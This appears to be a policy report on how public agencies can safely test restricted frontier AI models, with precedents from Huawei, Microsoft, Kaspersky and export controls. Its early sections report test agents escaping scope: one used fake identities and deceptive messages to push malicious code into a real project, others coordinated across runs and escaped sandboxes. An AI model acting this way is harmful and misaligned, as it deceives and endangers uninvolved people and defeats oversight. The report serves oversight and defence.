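When an agency tests a restricted model, outsiders may gain access to it through the agency's accounts or computers, and the model may attack people and systems outside the test. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos in April 2026, though not through a public agency. In July, AISI found that models it was testing had targeted real people.

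### Outsiders who reached Mythos

*How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) attributes the April episode to a chain of breaches of third-party tools and reports that information from a data breach helped the users get in. If this is right, Anthropic could choose its approved users carefully and still lose control of the model through weak security at other companies.

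A public agency with access would be another target for attackers, and its accounts would be especially worth stealing. AISI can have a model's cyber safeguards switched off, so someone who stole one of its logins might get a version that is not sold to anyone. Anthropic could cancel a stolen login once it noticed the misuse, but it could not take back weights stolen from an agency that hosted its own copy.

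In June, Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that the EU also had to set up a mechanism with appropriate safeguards before ENISA could have access. Neither the EU nor Anthropic has described this mechanism publicly. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 before its own secure platform was ready, so the first tests presumably ran on another system.

### AISI's test of July 2026

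AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times across two cyber ranges to compare a new range with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it gave the models live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block harmful requests, to measure the models' full capabilities. Both choices were standard in its cyber testing.

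In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns that these are counts, not rates, because AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions.

Counting runs is a little fairer than counting actions, since a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included at least one, as did one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not fully independent, because one agent publicly offered to work with others on the same challenge and left accounts for them, which later agents found and used.

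In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, on the false premise that this would help it reach its target inside the range. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer and sent deceptive messages to real people. The Hacker News reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

A 24-year-old student in Texas noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainer. Two accounts then argued with him in public, and he did not realise that an AI agent controlled both. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he began to doubt his judgement until he examined the code in an isolated environment, with some help from Claude. The maintainer rejected the code.

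AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being careful. It is uncomfortable that a government test relied on a busy open-source maintainer and a passer-by as its final safeguards.

AISI discovered the problem on the morning of Tuesday 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved. The activity had started on Saturday 25 July, but nobody had been watching the runs closely enough to notice.

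AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after the alert. By then it had told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. Some companies took months to disclose similar breaches.

### Why instructions were not enough

AISI's own mistakes contributed to the incident. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could only solve the task by going beyond its scope. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was unclear whether models with safety training needed this instruction. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so a better prompt would probably not have prevented every case.

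It was also unclear whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. If it had honestly mistaken them for part of the exercise, clearer information might have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this for AISI by rebuilding the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

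The researchers also edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks.

Anthropic ran its own replays of the incident from a particular point in the original run. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, and three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent. This is better evidence of a difference between models than AISI's original counts, because every model started from a similar position. The 83 per cent figure does not mean that Mythos 5 would misbehave in the same share of new tests.

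The problem is not limited to Mythos 5, as Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. An agency should still tell a model what is off limits, but it also needs technical barriers that work when the model doesn't follow the instruction.

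### Breaches in the companies' own tests

The companies and their contractors had similar failures. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but the test environment, provided by Irregular, was misconfigured and connected to the internet. Anthropic later put the total at four incidents, all in tests built by Irregular, after an automated search in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts.

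During another test with Irregular, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026). The target's invented name happened to match a real one. Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to one fault, which it fixed. In the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

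AISI connected its models to the internet on purpose, Irregular did so by mistake, and OpenAI's agents found their own way out. Deciding against internet access would therefore prevent only AISI's error. An agency also has to check that the connection is off and assume that a model good at hacking may find a way out anyway.

Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI test immediately. That may be true of tests on Anthropic's own systems, which would be a reason for an agency to test there. But the review of old runs suggests that Anthropic had not noticed the incidents at its contractor when they happened. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity either until Anthropic told them.

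### What AISI changed

After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it had made the three changes it had promised in August, with support from the NCSC:

- It tightened its controls on internet access. In August it had said that staff would have to justify such access, which had been the default in its cyber tests.
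- It introduced monitoring of evaluations as they run. The plan was for this to flag or block actions outside the test as they happen.
- It reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments. Its plans included checks that each task is correctly specified and that a model can solve it by the intended route.

AISI could then resume most of its evaluations. It described the changes as the first phase of continuing work. In August it had begun checking old tests for similar behaviour, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reported that it had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts. METR was to carry out an independent review, although the two organisations were still settling its scope. Such a review would be valuable because most of the public evidence about the incident comes from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made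 the model.

The pause lasted about two months. AISI had access to Astra for part of that time but was not running its riskiest cyber tests. A security failure can therefore interrupt a tester's work much as losing access can.

Stricter containment could also make tests less realistic, since real attackers can use the internet. But in November, two Astra models solved Zero Energy without an internet connection, so an offline test can still reveal very high ability. Testers can put common tools inside the range beforehand, but they may still underestimate a model that would have done better by looking something up online.

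### What a test site needs

These incidents suggest seven requirements for a site where an agency tests such models with their safeguards off. ENISA is not publicly known to meet any of them yet, although it is building a platform that should help with isolation.

| Requirement | In practice | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No internet access unless someone has justified it, and a check before each run that the barriers work | Secure platform planned for the end of 2026; current arrangements unknown |
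| Limited credentials | Separate accounts for each tester and each run, which expire when the work ends | Unknown |
| Live monitoring | Automatic blocking of actions outside the test, and a person who receives the alerts | Unknown |
| Authority to stop a run | Someone always on duty who can end every run without asking permission | Unknown |
| Incident reporting | Prompt notice to the people affected, the developer and the public | Unknown for its own tests |
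| Vetted staff | Security checks on all employees and contractors who can use the model | Unknown |
| Clear liability | A written agreement on who pays if the model harms an outsider | Unknown |

ENISA may well meet several of these requirements without having said so. Anthropic and the EU discussed security before ENISA got access, and Anthropic probably would not have agreed to that access without some of these protections.

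Isolation has to protect both the agency and everyone else. None of the agents in July tried to break out of AISI's sandbox into its other systems, so the incident is only weak evidence that the sandbox would have contained them. An agent can also learn about the agency from inside a sandbox. In April, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, and despite initial countermeasures it worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agency with intelligence secrets would have to prevent such leaks too.

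Testers can reduce the risk that a model mistakes a real system for a test target by choosing names carefully. In July, the Mythos 5 agent found its victims partly because names in the test range matched things on the real internet, and a similar coincidence led GPT-5.6 Sol to a real website. Internet address endings such as ".test" are reserved for testing and cannot belong to a real site, so a range that uses only such endings avoids one source of confusion.

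Monitoring has to be continuous, because a daily check could miss an attack as quick as the fastest one on Zero Energy. Monitoring software should also not rely too heavily on the model's written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, since a monitor might accept a model's claim that its target is simulated. A record of which computers the model is contacting is more reliable evidence.

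The weekend in July shows why someone must be able to stop a run at any hour. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre should agree in advance whose staff can do this on their shared platform. Muncaster reports that the British government said in October that the NCSC, AISI and the culture department would develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents.

An agency needs good records of its tests to report problems well. If it discovers a faulty setting three months after a test, it needs to know which runs used that setting and whom they might have affected. The agency has to keep these records itself, especially if it has asked the developer not to log its tests. It also has to protect them, because they may contain working attacks.

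Vetting can help prevent people from stealing or misusing access. It has to cover contractors, because the reported access to Mythos in April involved third-party tools. It would not have prevented the July incident, in which no employee is known to have acted maliciously.

Liability may be the hardest requirement to settle. If a model damaged a hospital's computers during a test, the hospital could blame the agency that ran the test, the contractor that built the range, or the model's developer, and each might have a reasonable defence. Nobody had to decide who was liable for AISI's incident, because AISI found no resulting harm and Anthropic publicly thanked AISI for its leadership. SC Media's commentary argues that testing contracts usually cover a single piece of work and should also cover the underlying infrastructure. Under such a contract, a customer could find out later whether a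 fault in the contractor's systems had affected its tests.

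## Precedents for inspecting a supplier's secrets: Huawei, Microsoft and Kaspersky

Governments had persuaded companies to let them inspect closed technology long before frontier models appeared. Microsoft, the Chinese network equipment maker Huawei and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky each let outsiders examine their source code, the readable text from which a program is built. All three hoped to keep customers who feared that their products contained spying tools or dangerous flaws.

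| | Huawei | Microsoft | Kaspersky |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors saw | Source code, equipment and designs | Source code of Windows and other products | Source code and updates of its antivirus products |
| Who inspected | Huawei employees with British security clearance | Governments and international bodies that joined a programme | Governments, customers and business partners |
| Where | Banbury, Oxfordshire | Online and at several centres, including Brussels | At several centres, the first in Zurich |
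| Who paid | Huawei, though the British government paid for the audit | Microsoft, which charges members no fee | Kaspersky |
| What became public | Yearly reports on the findings | Very little, because members sign secrecy agreements | Mainly Kaspersky's own statements |
| What followed | "Limited assurance", then removal from 5G networks | Most members kept using Windows | American bans and a German warning |

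### The centre in Banbury

Huawei became important to British telecoms in 2004, when it won a contract for BT's major network upgrade. It later supplied most of the other large operators. In 2010 the company and the government agreed on arrangements to manage the risks, and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury that November. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*, Huawei owned and fully funded the centre, but the centre's main obligation was to meet GCHQ's requirements.

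The staff worked for Huawei and needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services hold. New recruits worked under escort until they had it, which typically took six months. Three recruits failed the checks in 2017 and one in 2018, and all four had to leave. The managing director in 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ.

In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised Huawei's Cyber Security Evaluation Centre as a "self-policing arrangement", according to Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"*. The committee wanted GCHQ employees to staff the centre or, at least, stronger oversight and a bigger government role in choosing the staff, according to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). The National Security Adviser reviewed the centre that December and thought it was already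 independent enough. The adviser concluded that leaving it inside Huawei was the best way to keep complete access to the company's products, code and engineers, but recommended an oversight board.

The board first met in 2014. Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, chaired it and remained chair when he became the NCSC's first chief executive. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments, Huawei, BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed, so Huawei had no veto.

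Each year the accountants Ernst & Young, paid by the British government, checked whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered with the centre's budget, hiring or reports. They found no major problems, but some of the minor ones show how much the centre still depended on the company. In 2020 Huawei was late in meeting six of the centre's nine hardware requests. That December, the letter giving the centre's managing director authority over money and staff expired, and Huawei was late to replace it.

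The NCSC, not the auditors, judged the technical work, even though it also approved the centre's programme and chaired the board. This arrangement protected the centre from Huawei, but no outsider checked whether the NCSC was asking the right questions.

When the centre found a flaw, it normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If the flaw was nationally significant, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while the British side protected its networks, and it did so in 2019. Board members had to keep what they learned confidential unless the owner of the information agreed to its release. But the board published a report every year, and from 2015 to 2021 its members approved each one unanimously and decided that none needed a secret annex.

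### Matching the inspected code to the running code

A router or a phone mast runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. If Huawei had sent one set of source code to Banbury and used a slightly different one for the equipment it sold, the inspectors could have read every line they were given without detecting the difference.

The obvious check is to compile the inspected code and compare the result with the binary in the network. The two may differ, for example because the compiler recorded the build time, but the inspectors should be able to explain every difference. The board called this "binary equivalence".

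For years the centre could not do this. It had also been reading incomplete code, because Huawei's headquarters had extracted only part of each product's source code to send to Banbury. Huawei delivered everything again by the end of 2017, and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* notes that every new package contained more code than the old one. By then, after a joint effort, the centre could repeatedly build only one product from source, a piece of broadband equipment. No operator could use that version, because it depended on other software versions that were not in British networks.

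The cause was the way Huawei built its software. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, the computers that compiled the code held leftovers from earlier builds, and some build tools were out of date or could produce different results from the same source. The centre and the NCSC concluded that Huawei would do better to redesign the whole build process than to keep matching products one at a time.

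The centre had matched eight product builds by the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, but the NCSC regarded this as a "bespoke project" that Huawei might not keep up. Huawei also supplied the four British operators with five different versions of its 5G base station. The centre had to analyse each version separately and could not rely on inspectors' findings from other countries.

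Even a perfect match would have shown only that the inspectors had read the right code, and they would still have had to find the flaws in it.

### "Limited assurance"

Until 2017 the HCSEC Oversight Board told the National Security Adviser each year that the risks from Huawei had been "sufficiently mitigated". Its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) repeated this verdict, even though that year's full report already described the incomplete code and the builds that nobody could repeat. In July 2018 the board said it could give only "limited assurance".

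Its two reasons were the missing link between source code and binary, and Huawei's use of another company's old operating system on a very large number of circuit boards. That company was due to end normal support in 2020, often well before the products reached the end of their life, and flaws found after that might have gone unfixed.

In 2019 the board repeated the verdict and reported no material progress. The centre's 38 staff had completed 39 product evaluations the year before and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the operators. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board described this as a proposed budget for activities the company had not yet specified.

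The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. Huawei's chairman, Guo Ping, went further and said the report showed that the company's equipment had no "backdoors", meaning secret ways in (Huawei, 2019). The board had not said that, and it had little basis for doing so because the centre could not show that it had read the code running in British networks. That failure also weakens any claim that the inspectors had cleared Huawei of spying, though it is not evidence that Huawei did spy.

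The NCSC argued that finding so many problems proved the arrangement was working. That is fair as far as finding flaws goes, but inspection was less successful at changing the company. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for home and office connections, and Huawei introduced another major problem while fixing them. The NCSC then made Huawei rewrite the code. Huawei took 18 months to start replacing the old operating system in British networks, and only 17 per cent of the affected boards had been updated or replaced by the end of 2019.

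Progress was faster in 2020. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported that year, and only a quarter of the old boards still needed attention. The Oversight Board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. Inspectors could get particular flaws fixed, but after ten years the company was still producing new ones of the same kind.

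### Why Britain decided to remove Huawei

The timing suggests these findings were not enough to end Huawei's role. In January 2020, eighteen months after the first "limited assurance" verdict, the government still allowed operators to use Huawei equipment within limits, on condition that the centre continued its work. In July the government told operators to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment and to remove what they had by 2027.

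In between, on 15 May, the United States tightened its sanctions by restricting the transfer to Huawei of items made with American technology, wherever the maker was. The NCSC saw two problems for its inspections. The first was that Huawei might no longer be legally able to send equipment, designs or binaries to Banbury, because the centre there was part of Huawei's British company, which was itself under sanctions. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the American list.

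The second problem was harder to solve. Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, or build chips without American tools, a job the NCSC thought would normally take decades. The inspectors would then face new equipment, perhaps made with tools that nobody outside Huawei had tested. The NCSC thought gaining confidence in this equipment would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

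The inspectors' earlier work influenced this judgement, because Huawei's poor engineering gave the NCSC little reason to trust a hurried redesign. Ministers may also have had diplomatic reasons, since the United States had been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei for some time. The oversight board had no input into the decision.

The NCSC advised against removing all Huawei equipment quickly. It judged that replacing so much of the national network in a short time would be more dangerous than keeping equipment whose defects it understood fairly well, largely because of the centre's work. It also allowed operators to keep buying Huawei's fibre equipment for a while, because there was only one other established supplier.

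### Microsoft's Government Security Program

Microsoft started its Government Security Program in 2003, when some governments were considering Linux, a rival to Windows whose source code anyone can read. Members can read the source code of Windows and other Microsoft products for free, and they receive technical information about threats. Microsoft also shares information about flaws early, which is a different kind of precedent from letting members inspect source code.

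After the American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013, foreign customers wanted more reassurance that Microsoft had not built access for American spies into its software. The company opened a "transparency center" at its headquarters near Seattle in 2014 and another in Brussels in 2015. European government officials could examine code in a secure room at the Brussels center.

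Members sign non-disclosure agreements and have published almost nothing about what they found. A hospital that uses Windows therefore cannot tell how long its government spent examining the code. There is also no equivalent of the Banbury board to report if inspectors were shown incomplete code.

Access to the code did not settle the question of trust either. China joined Microsoft's code-sharing programme in 2003, but in 2014 it barred Windows 8 from new government computers. Russia was also an early member. Both countries have spy agencies that could use a flaw in Windows, and an official who found one in the code might not tell Microsoft. The company seems to have accepted this risk for the sake of sales.

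### Kaspersky's transparency centres

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products, and Congress later wrote a ban into law. The company announced a "Global Transparency Initiative" the following month. It opened its first centre in Zurich in 2018 and later added others in Europe, Asia and the Americas. Visitors can read the source code and the updates, and compile the code to check that it matches the software Kaspersky distributes. On paper, Kaspersky offered this check from the start, while the inspectors in Banbury had taken years to get it.

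The restrictions continued anyway. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the German cyber agency BSI warned against using Kaspersky's antivirus software. In 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the company from selling its software in the United States and from updating copies already in use there. Kaspersky had offered to let independent reviewers check its products, but the department decided that only a ban would be enough.

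The BSI was concerned that the Russian state could force Kaspersky to attack its own customers, or use the company's systems without its knowledge. Neither agency based its decision on a backdoor in the code. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and can send suspicious files back to its maker. It also receives new instructions many times a day, so inspecting the code cannot rule out a harmful update later. Opening more centres would not have changed the Russian state's power over Kaspersky's staff in Moscow.

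### What carries over to AI models

The Banbury arrangement shows that a company can pay for inspections without controlling them. An AI developer could fund a laboratory in which vetted staff test its models, while a public agency chose the tests and outside auditors checked for interference. The agency would not have to pay the large computing bills. Such a laboratory presumably could not carry out the Commission's own evaluations under the EU AI Act, because its staff would work for the company they were evaluating.

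Inspectors of AI models also need to know that they have tested the version people use. In one respect this is easier than it was with Huawei, because the developer does not have to compile a model's weights again for each customer. An agency can record a cryptographic hash of the weights it tested and compare it with the hash of the weights in use to detect any change to the file.

But the weights are only part of the product. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, differ mainly in their safeguards, so comparing hashes of their weights would miss the most important difference between them. The agency would also have to record the filters, the standing instructions and the tools connected to the model. And because the developer normally runs the model on its own computers, somebody has to confirm that the file with the right hash is the one being used to serve customers. An inspector at the data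 centre could do this, as could special hardware that reports which software it is running.

An agency without such access could send the same questions to the tested model and the public one and compare the answers. This would reveal a large difference quickly but take longer to reveal a rare one. If the two models behaved differently on one question in 1,000, the agency would need about 3,000 random questions for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such question. It would also have to distinguish that difference from ordinary variation, because the same model often gives different answers to the same question.

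The Banbury board also set a good example by telling the public how much confidence it had and why, without explaining how to attack British phone networks. The NCSC and AISI, or ENISA, could issue a similar yearly statement about frontier models, listing the versions they had tested, for how long and with which safeguards, and what they had been unable to check. A verdict of "limited assurance" would be more useful than just announcing that an agency has access, and it would not reveal how to misuse the model.

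The American sanctions of 2020 threatened to cut off Britain's inspectors even though Britain had vetted staff, a secure building and a cooperative company. In June 2026 another American order ended foreign access to Mythos 5 within days of its release. A British or European agency can negotiate excellent terms with a developer and still lose the benefit of them through an American order.

### What does not carry over

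Huawei engineers wrote the faulty code that the Banbury staff found, so a skilled reader could point to a line and explain what was wrong. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and researchers cannot yet tell from them whether the model can take over a company network. Even an agency with every file Anthropic owns would have to run the model and watch what it does, and the result would depend on how hard the testers tried.

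Anthropic also releases models too quickly for inspections on the Banbury centre's schedule. The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years. Anthropic released Mythos 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after that. At that rate, about ten versions would appear between inspections. Agencies would have to rely on quick automated tests for most of them and save long tests for models that seem much more capable.

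Huawei also needed British approval more than AI developers do. It wanted to sell equipment to British operators, and the NCSC could make its inspections a condition of those sales. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, and Britain had no similar sale to delay. The EU has more leverage, but only over models that developers want to sell there.

Finally, the inspectors may want to use the model themselves. The NCSC had little use for Huawei base stations, so it lost nothing by publishing an unflattering report, but an agency that depends on Mythos would have more to lose. The Banbury arrangement avoided most of this conflict because the operators bought the equipment and the NCSC judged it. Britain could similarly leave published verdicts on models to AISI and let other departments negotiate as customers, though ministers who want both the verdicts and access to the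 model would still have to deal with the same company.

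## Precedents for sharing dangerous security knowledge with selected governments and firms

The Banbury inspectors were trying to find out whether a product was safe to use. When people already agree that something is both dangerous and useful, they have to decide who may hold it. Microsoft has faced this problem since 2008 with details of flaws in its own software, and a group of exporting countries has since 2013 with hacking tools. In 2024 Britain and the United States began to deal with it for unreleased AI models.

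### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Hackers and security companies used to race to find the flaws by studying the patches once they came out, according to an April 2021 Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which began in 2008, gives security companies a head start. An antivirus company that knows about a flaw in advance can write a rule that blocks attacks on it, so its customers have some protection until they install the patch. In Microsoft's *Security through collaboration*, an employee explained that attackers were developing exploits much faster than before.

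Microsoft's current *MAPP Criteria* requires an applicant to sell security products that protect Microsoft's customers, and to write its own protective rules instead of using another company's. The applicant must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, show that it can keep the information safe, and declare any duty to report vulnerabilities to others. It must not make products for attacking networks, which excludes sellers of penetration testing tools, even though companies buy these to test their own defences. Microsoft makes the final decision at its "sole discretion".

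New members normally get details 24 hours before the patches are released. Members with a good record can get them five days before, and a few invited companies help Microsoft check its guidance even earlier. After each release, members must report on how useful the information was and which flaws their products blocked. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that don't meet its requirements.

These rules would not suit the NCSC or ENISA, which do not sell security products. Microsoft has a separate scheme for national response teams and similar bodies, but it offers only lists of malicious web addresses and digital fingerprints of genuine Microsoft files, not early details of flaws. A commercial antivirus company in MAPP can therefore learn of a flaw before the public agency that has to warn hospitals about it.

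### One confirmed breach and two suspected leaks

On 13 March 2012 Microsoft patched a major flaw in Windows. Two days later it learned that someone had published proof-of-concept code that could use the flaw to crash unpatched machines. Wee (2012), writing for Microsoft in *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020*, said the code's details appeared to match information the company had shared in confidence with members of the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP).

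Microsoft then expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. Wee announced the decision in *MAPP update taking action to decrease risk of information disclosure*. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*, Microsoft did not explain how it had identified the company or exactly what the company had done. Outsiders therefore have to trust Microsoft's investigation, but Microsoft did publicly name a company and state a conclusion, which it has not done in either of the later cases.

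In 2021 the suspected leak involved Microsoft Exchange, which runs company email. Microsoft told its top tier of members about a critical flaw around 18 February and released the patch on 2 March. Attackers compromised more than 60,000 email systems, many of them in the last weekend of February. TechCentral cites people familiar with Microsoft's inquiry as saying it focused on at least two Chinese members. Microsoft declined to discuss possible leaks. Security researchers have traced the first attacks to January, before Microsoft shared the details, so a leak could explain the sudden growth in attacks but not how they began.

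The third case concerned SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents. Microsoft notified members of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025, and first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July (Satter, *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*). Attackers breached more than 400 organisations, including the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for at least some of the attacks, an accusation Beijing denied. Asked about a leak, a Microsoft spokesman told Bloomberg there were "multiple working theories on the cause" (Claims Journal, 2025).

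Timing alone is fairly weak evidence of a leak. Members always hear about a flaw shortly before the patch, and an attack on an unpatched flaw also has to happen before the patch, so the two will sometimes fall close together by chance. The matching details in 2012 were better evidence because they pointed to the information members had been given.

### The limits on Chinese members

A 2021 Chinese law requires companies and researchers who find a vulnerability to report it to a government ministry within 48 hours. A Chinese member of MAPP might therefore be unable to obey the law without breaking its promises to Microsoft. In July 2025 Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to members in countries with such laws. It said they would instead get a general written description when the patches came out. Under its current rules, they get the description six hours before the patches.

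The shorter notice matters because of the 48-hour reporting deadline. A member with five days' notice could wait the full 48 hours and still report the flaw three days before the patch. A member with six hours' notice might report it at once, but Chinese officials would have only a few hours before the patch and no working code. The restriction reduces the damage from a leak even if no one can prove that one occurred.

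The rule depends on a member's legal duties and does not mention nationality. This is easier to defend than a ban on Chinese companies, since an honest member can still be legally required to tell its government. But Microsoft has removed a Chinese company for other reasons. TechCentral reports that Microsoft dropped Qihoo 360 in 2020 after the United States put export controls on the company, which Microsoft had named a top contributor a year earlier.

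Microsoft had reasons to keep the others. Members share information about attacks with Microsoft, so it would have lost a source of intelligence by expelling them. It also made about 2 per cent of its sales in China. Other customers bear part of the risk of this choice but have no say in who joins.

### Export controls on hacking tools

During the Arab uprisings that began in 2010, it became clear that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to control exports of such software (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). The arrangement, which then had 41 member countries, sets out which weapons and dual-use items (with both civilian and military uses) should need an export licence. Existing members admit new countries by consensus. The group cannot force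 its members to act, so each government must write the controls into its own law and decide who gets a licence.

The 2013 text defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. To meet the definition, the software also had to either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program ran instructions from outside. Many exploits fit this definition.

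The members controlled products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. They also controlled the "technology" for developing such software, which includes technical know-how. They apparently hoped to restrict the spying kits that companies sold to governments while leaving researchers free to exchange samples of malicious code.

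Researchers objected that the word "technology" would cover ordinary disclosure. If someone in Manchester found a flaw in an American program and sent its maker a note on how to exploit it, the note could count as technology for developing intrusion software and need a licence. In that case, the maker would have to wait for a British official to approve it before starting on a patch.

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security*, gave examples of useful software that the definition also covered. One was Microsoft's Detours library, which intercepts and changes the way programs run, as programmers need to do to monitor, debug or patch software. They also warned that the definition covered tools that generate exploits automatically, as Claude Mythos Preview now can, even though defenders use such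 tools to decide which flaws to fix first.

In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules under which a researcher might have needed a licence to give an exploit to a foreign national. It withdrew them after security companies and researchers protested. Just Security says supporters of the controls wanted to regulate commercial spyware such as FinFisher but not information about vulnerabilities, and argues that the wording did not clearly make that distinction.

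The United States failed to get the wording changed in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The members replaced "operation" and "communication" with the narrower "command and control", and exempted software that only delivers updates authorised by a system's owner. They also exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on technology. Katie Moussouris, a technical expert in the talks, wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that export paperwork under the old wording could have delayed the response to an attack like WannaCry by days or weeks.

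### The exemptions in British and EU law

Britain controls intrusion software under entries 4A005, 4D004 and 4E001 of the *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), which includes both exemptions. According to guidelines from the Council of the European Union, Annex I of the EU's dual-use regulation has matching entries. That regulation also applies in Northern Ireland. In Britain, exporting a controlled item without the right licence is a crime (*UK strategic export controls*, 2023).

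The British list defines vulnerability disclosure as identifying a flaw, reporting it to people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. If AISI found a flaw while testing a model, it could therefore send the details to the product's maker or to a foreign CSIRT coordinating the repair. The exemption fits less well if AISI sends a working exploit to a foreign testing body so the two can compare models, because that body would not be repairing the flaw. Whether AISI needed a licence would depend on what it sent, so it would be sensible to check before agreeing to a joint test.

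A general AI model probably falls outside the British and EU entries, because its maker did not specially design it to generate intrusion software. A version modified to write exploits would be harder to exclude. The EU regulation also has a catch-all rule for unlisted surveillance tools that might help a government repress people. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, thinks this could cover vulnerability scanners, which suggests that a French company like Mistral might have to consider the rule.

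Governments are still cautious about exporting hacking tools, even to friendly countries. In June 2026 Britain introduced an open licence that lets registered exporters send many dual-use items to low-risk destinations without applying each time. Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces new Open General Export Licence for dual-use items* (2026) lists South Korea and Singapore among the new destinations, but the licence does not cover exports to these countries of software that controls intrusion software or technology for developing it.

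The controls have a mixed record. The EU adopted them in 2015, but Hinck notes that revelations about European companies selling surveillance kits to rulers in the Middle East continued. How strictly the controls are applied depends on the governments that grant the licences, and some of those governments wanted the sales.

### The UK-US tests of 2024

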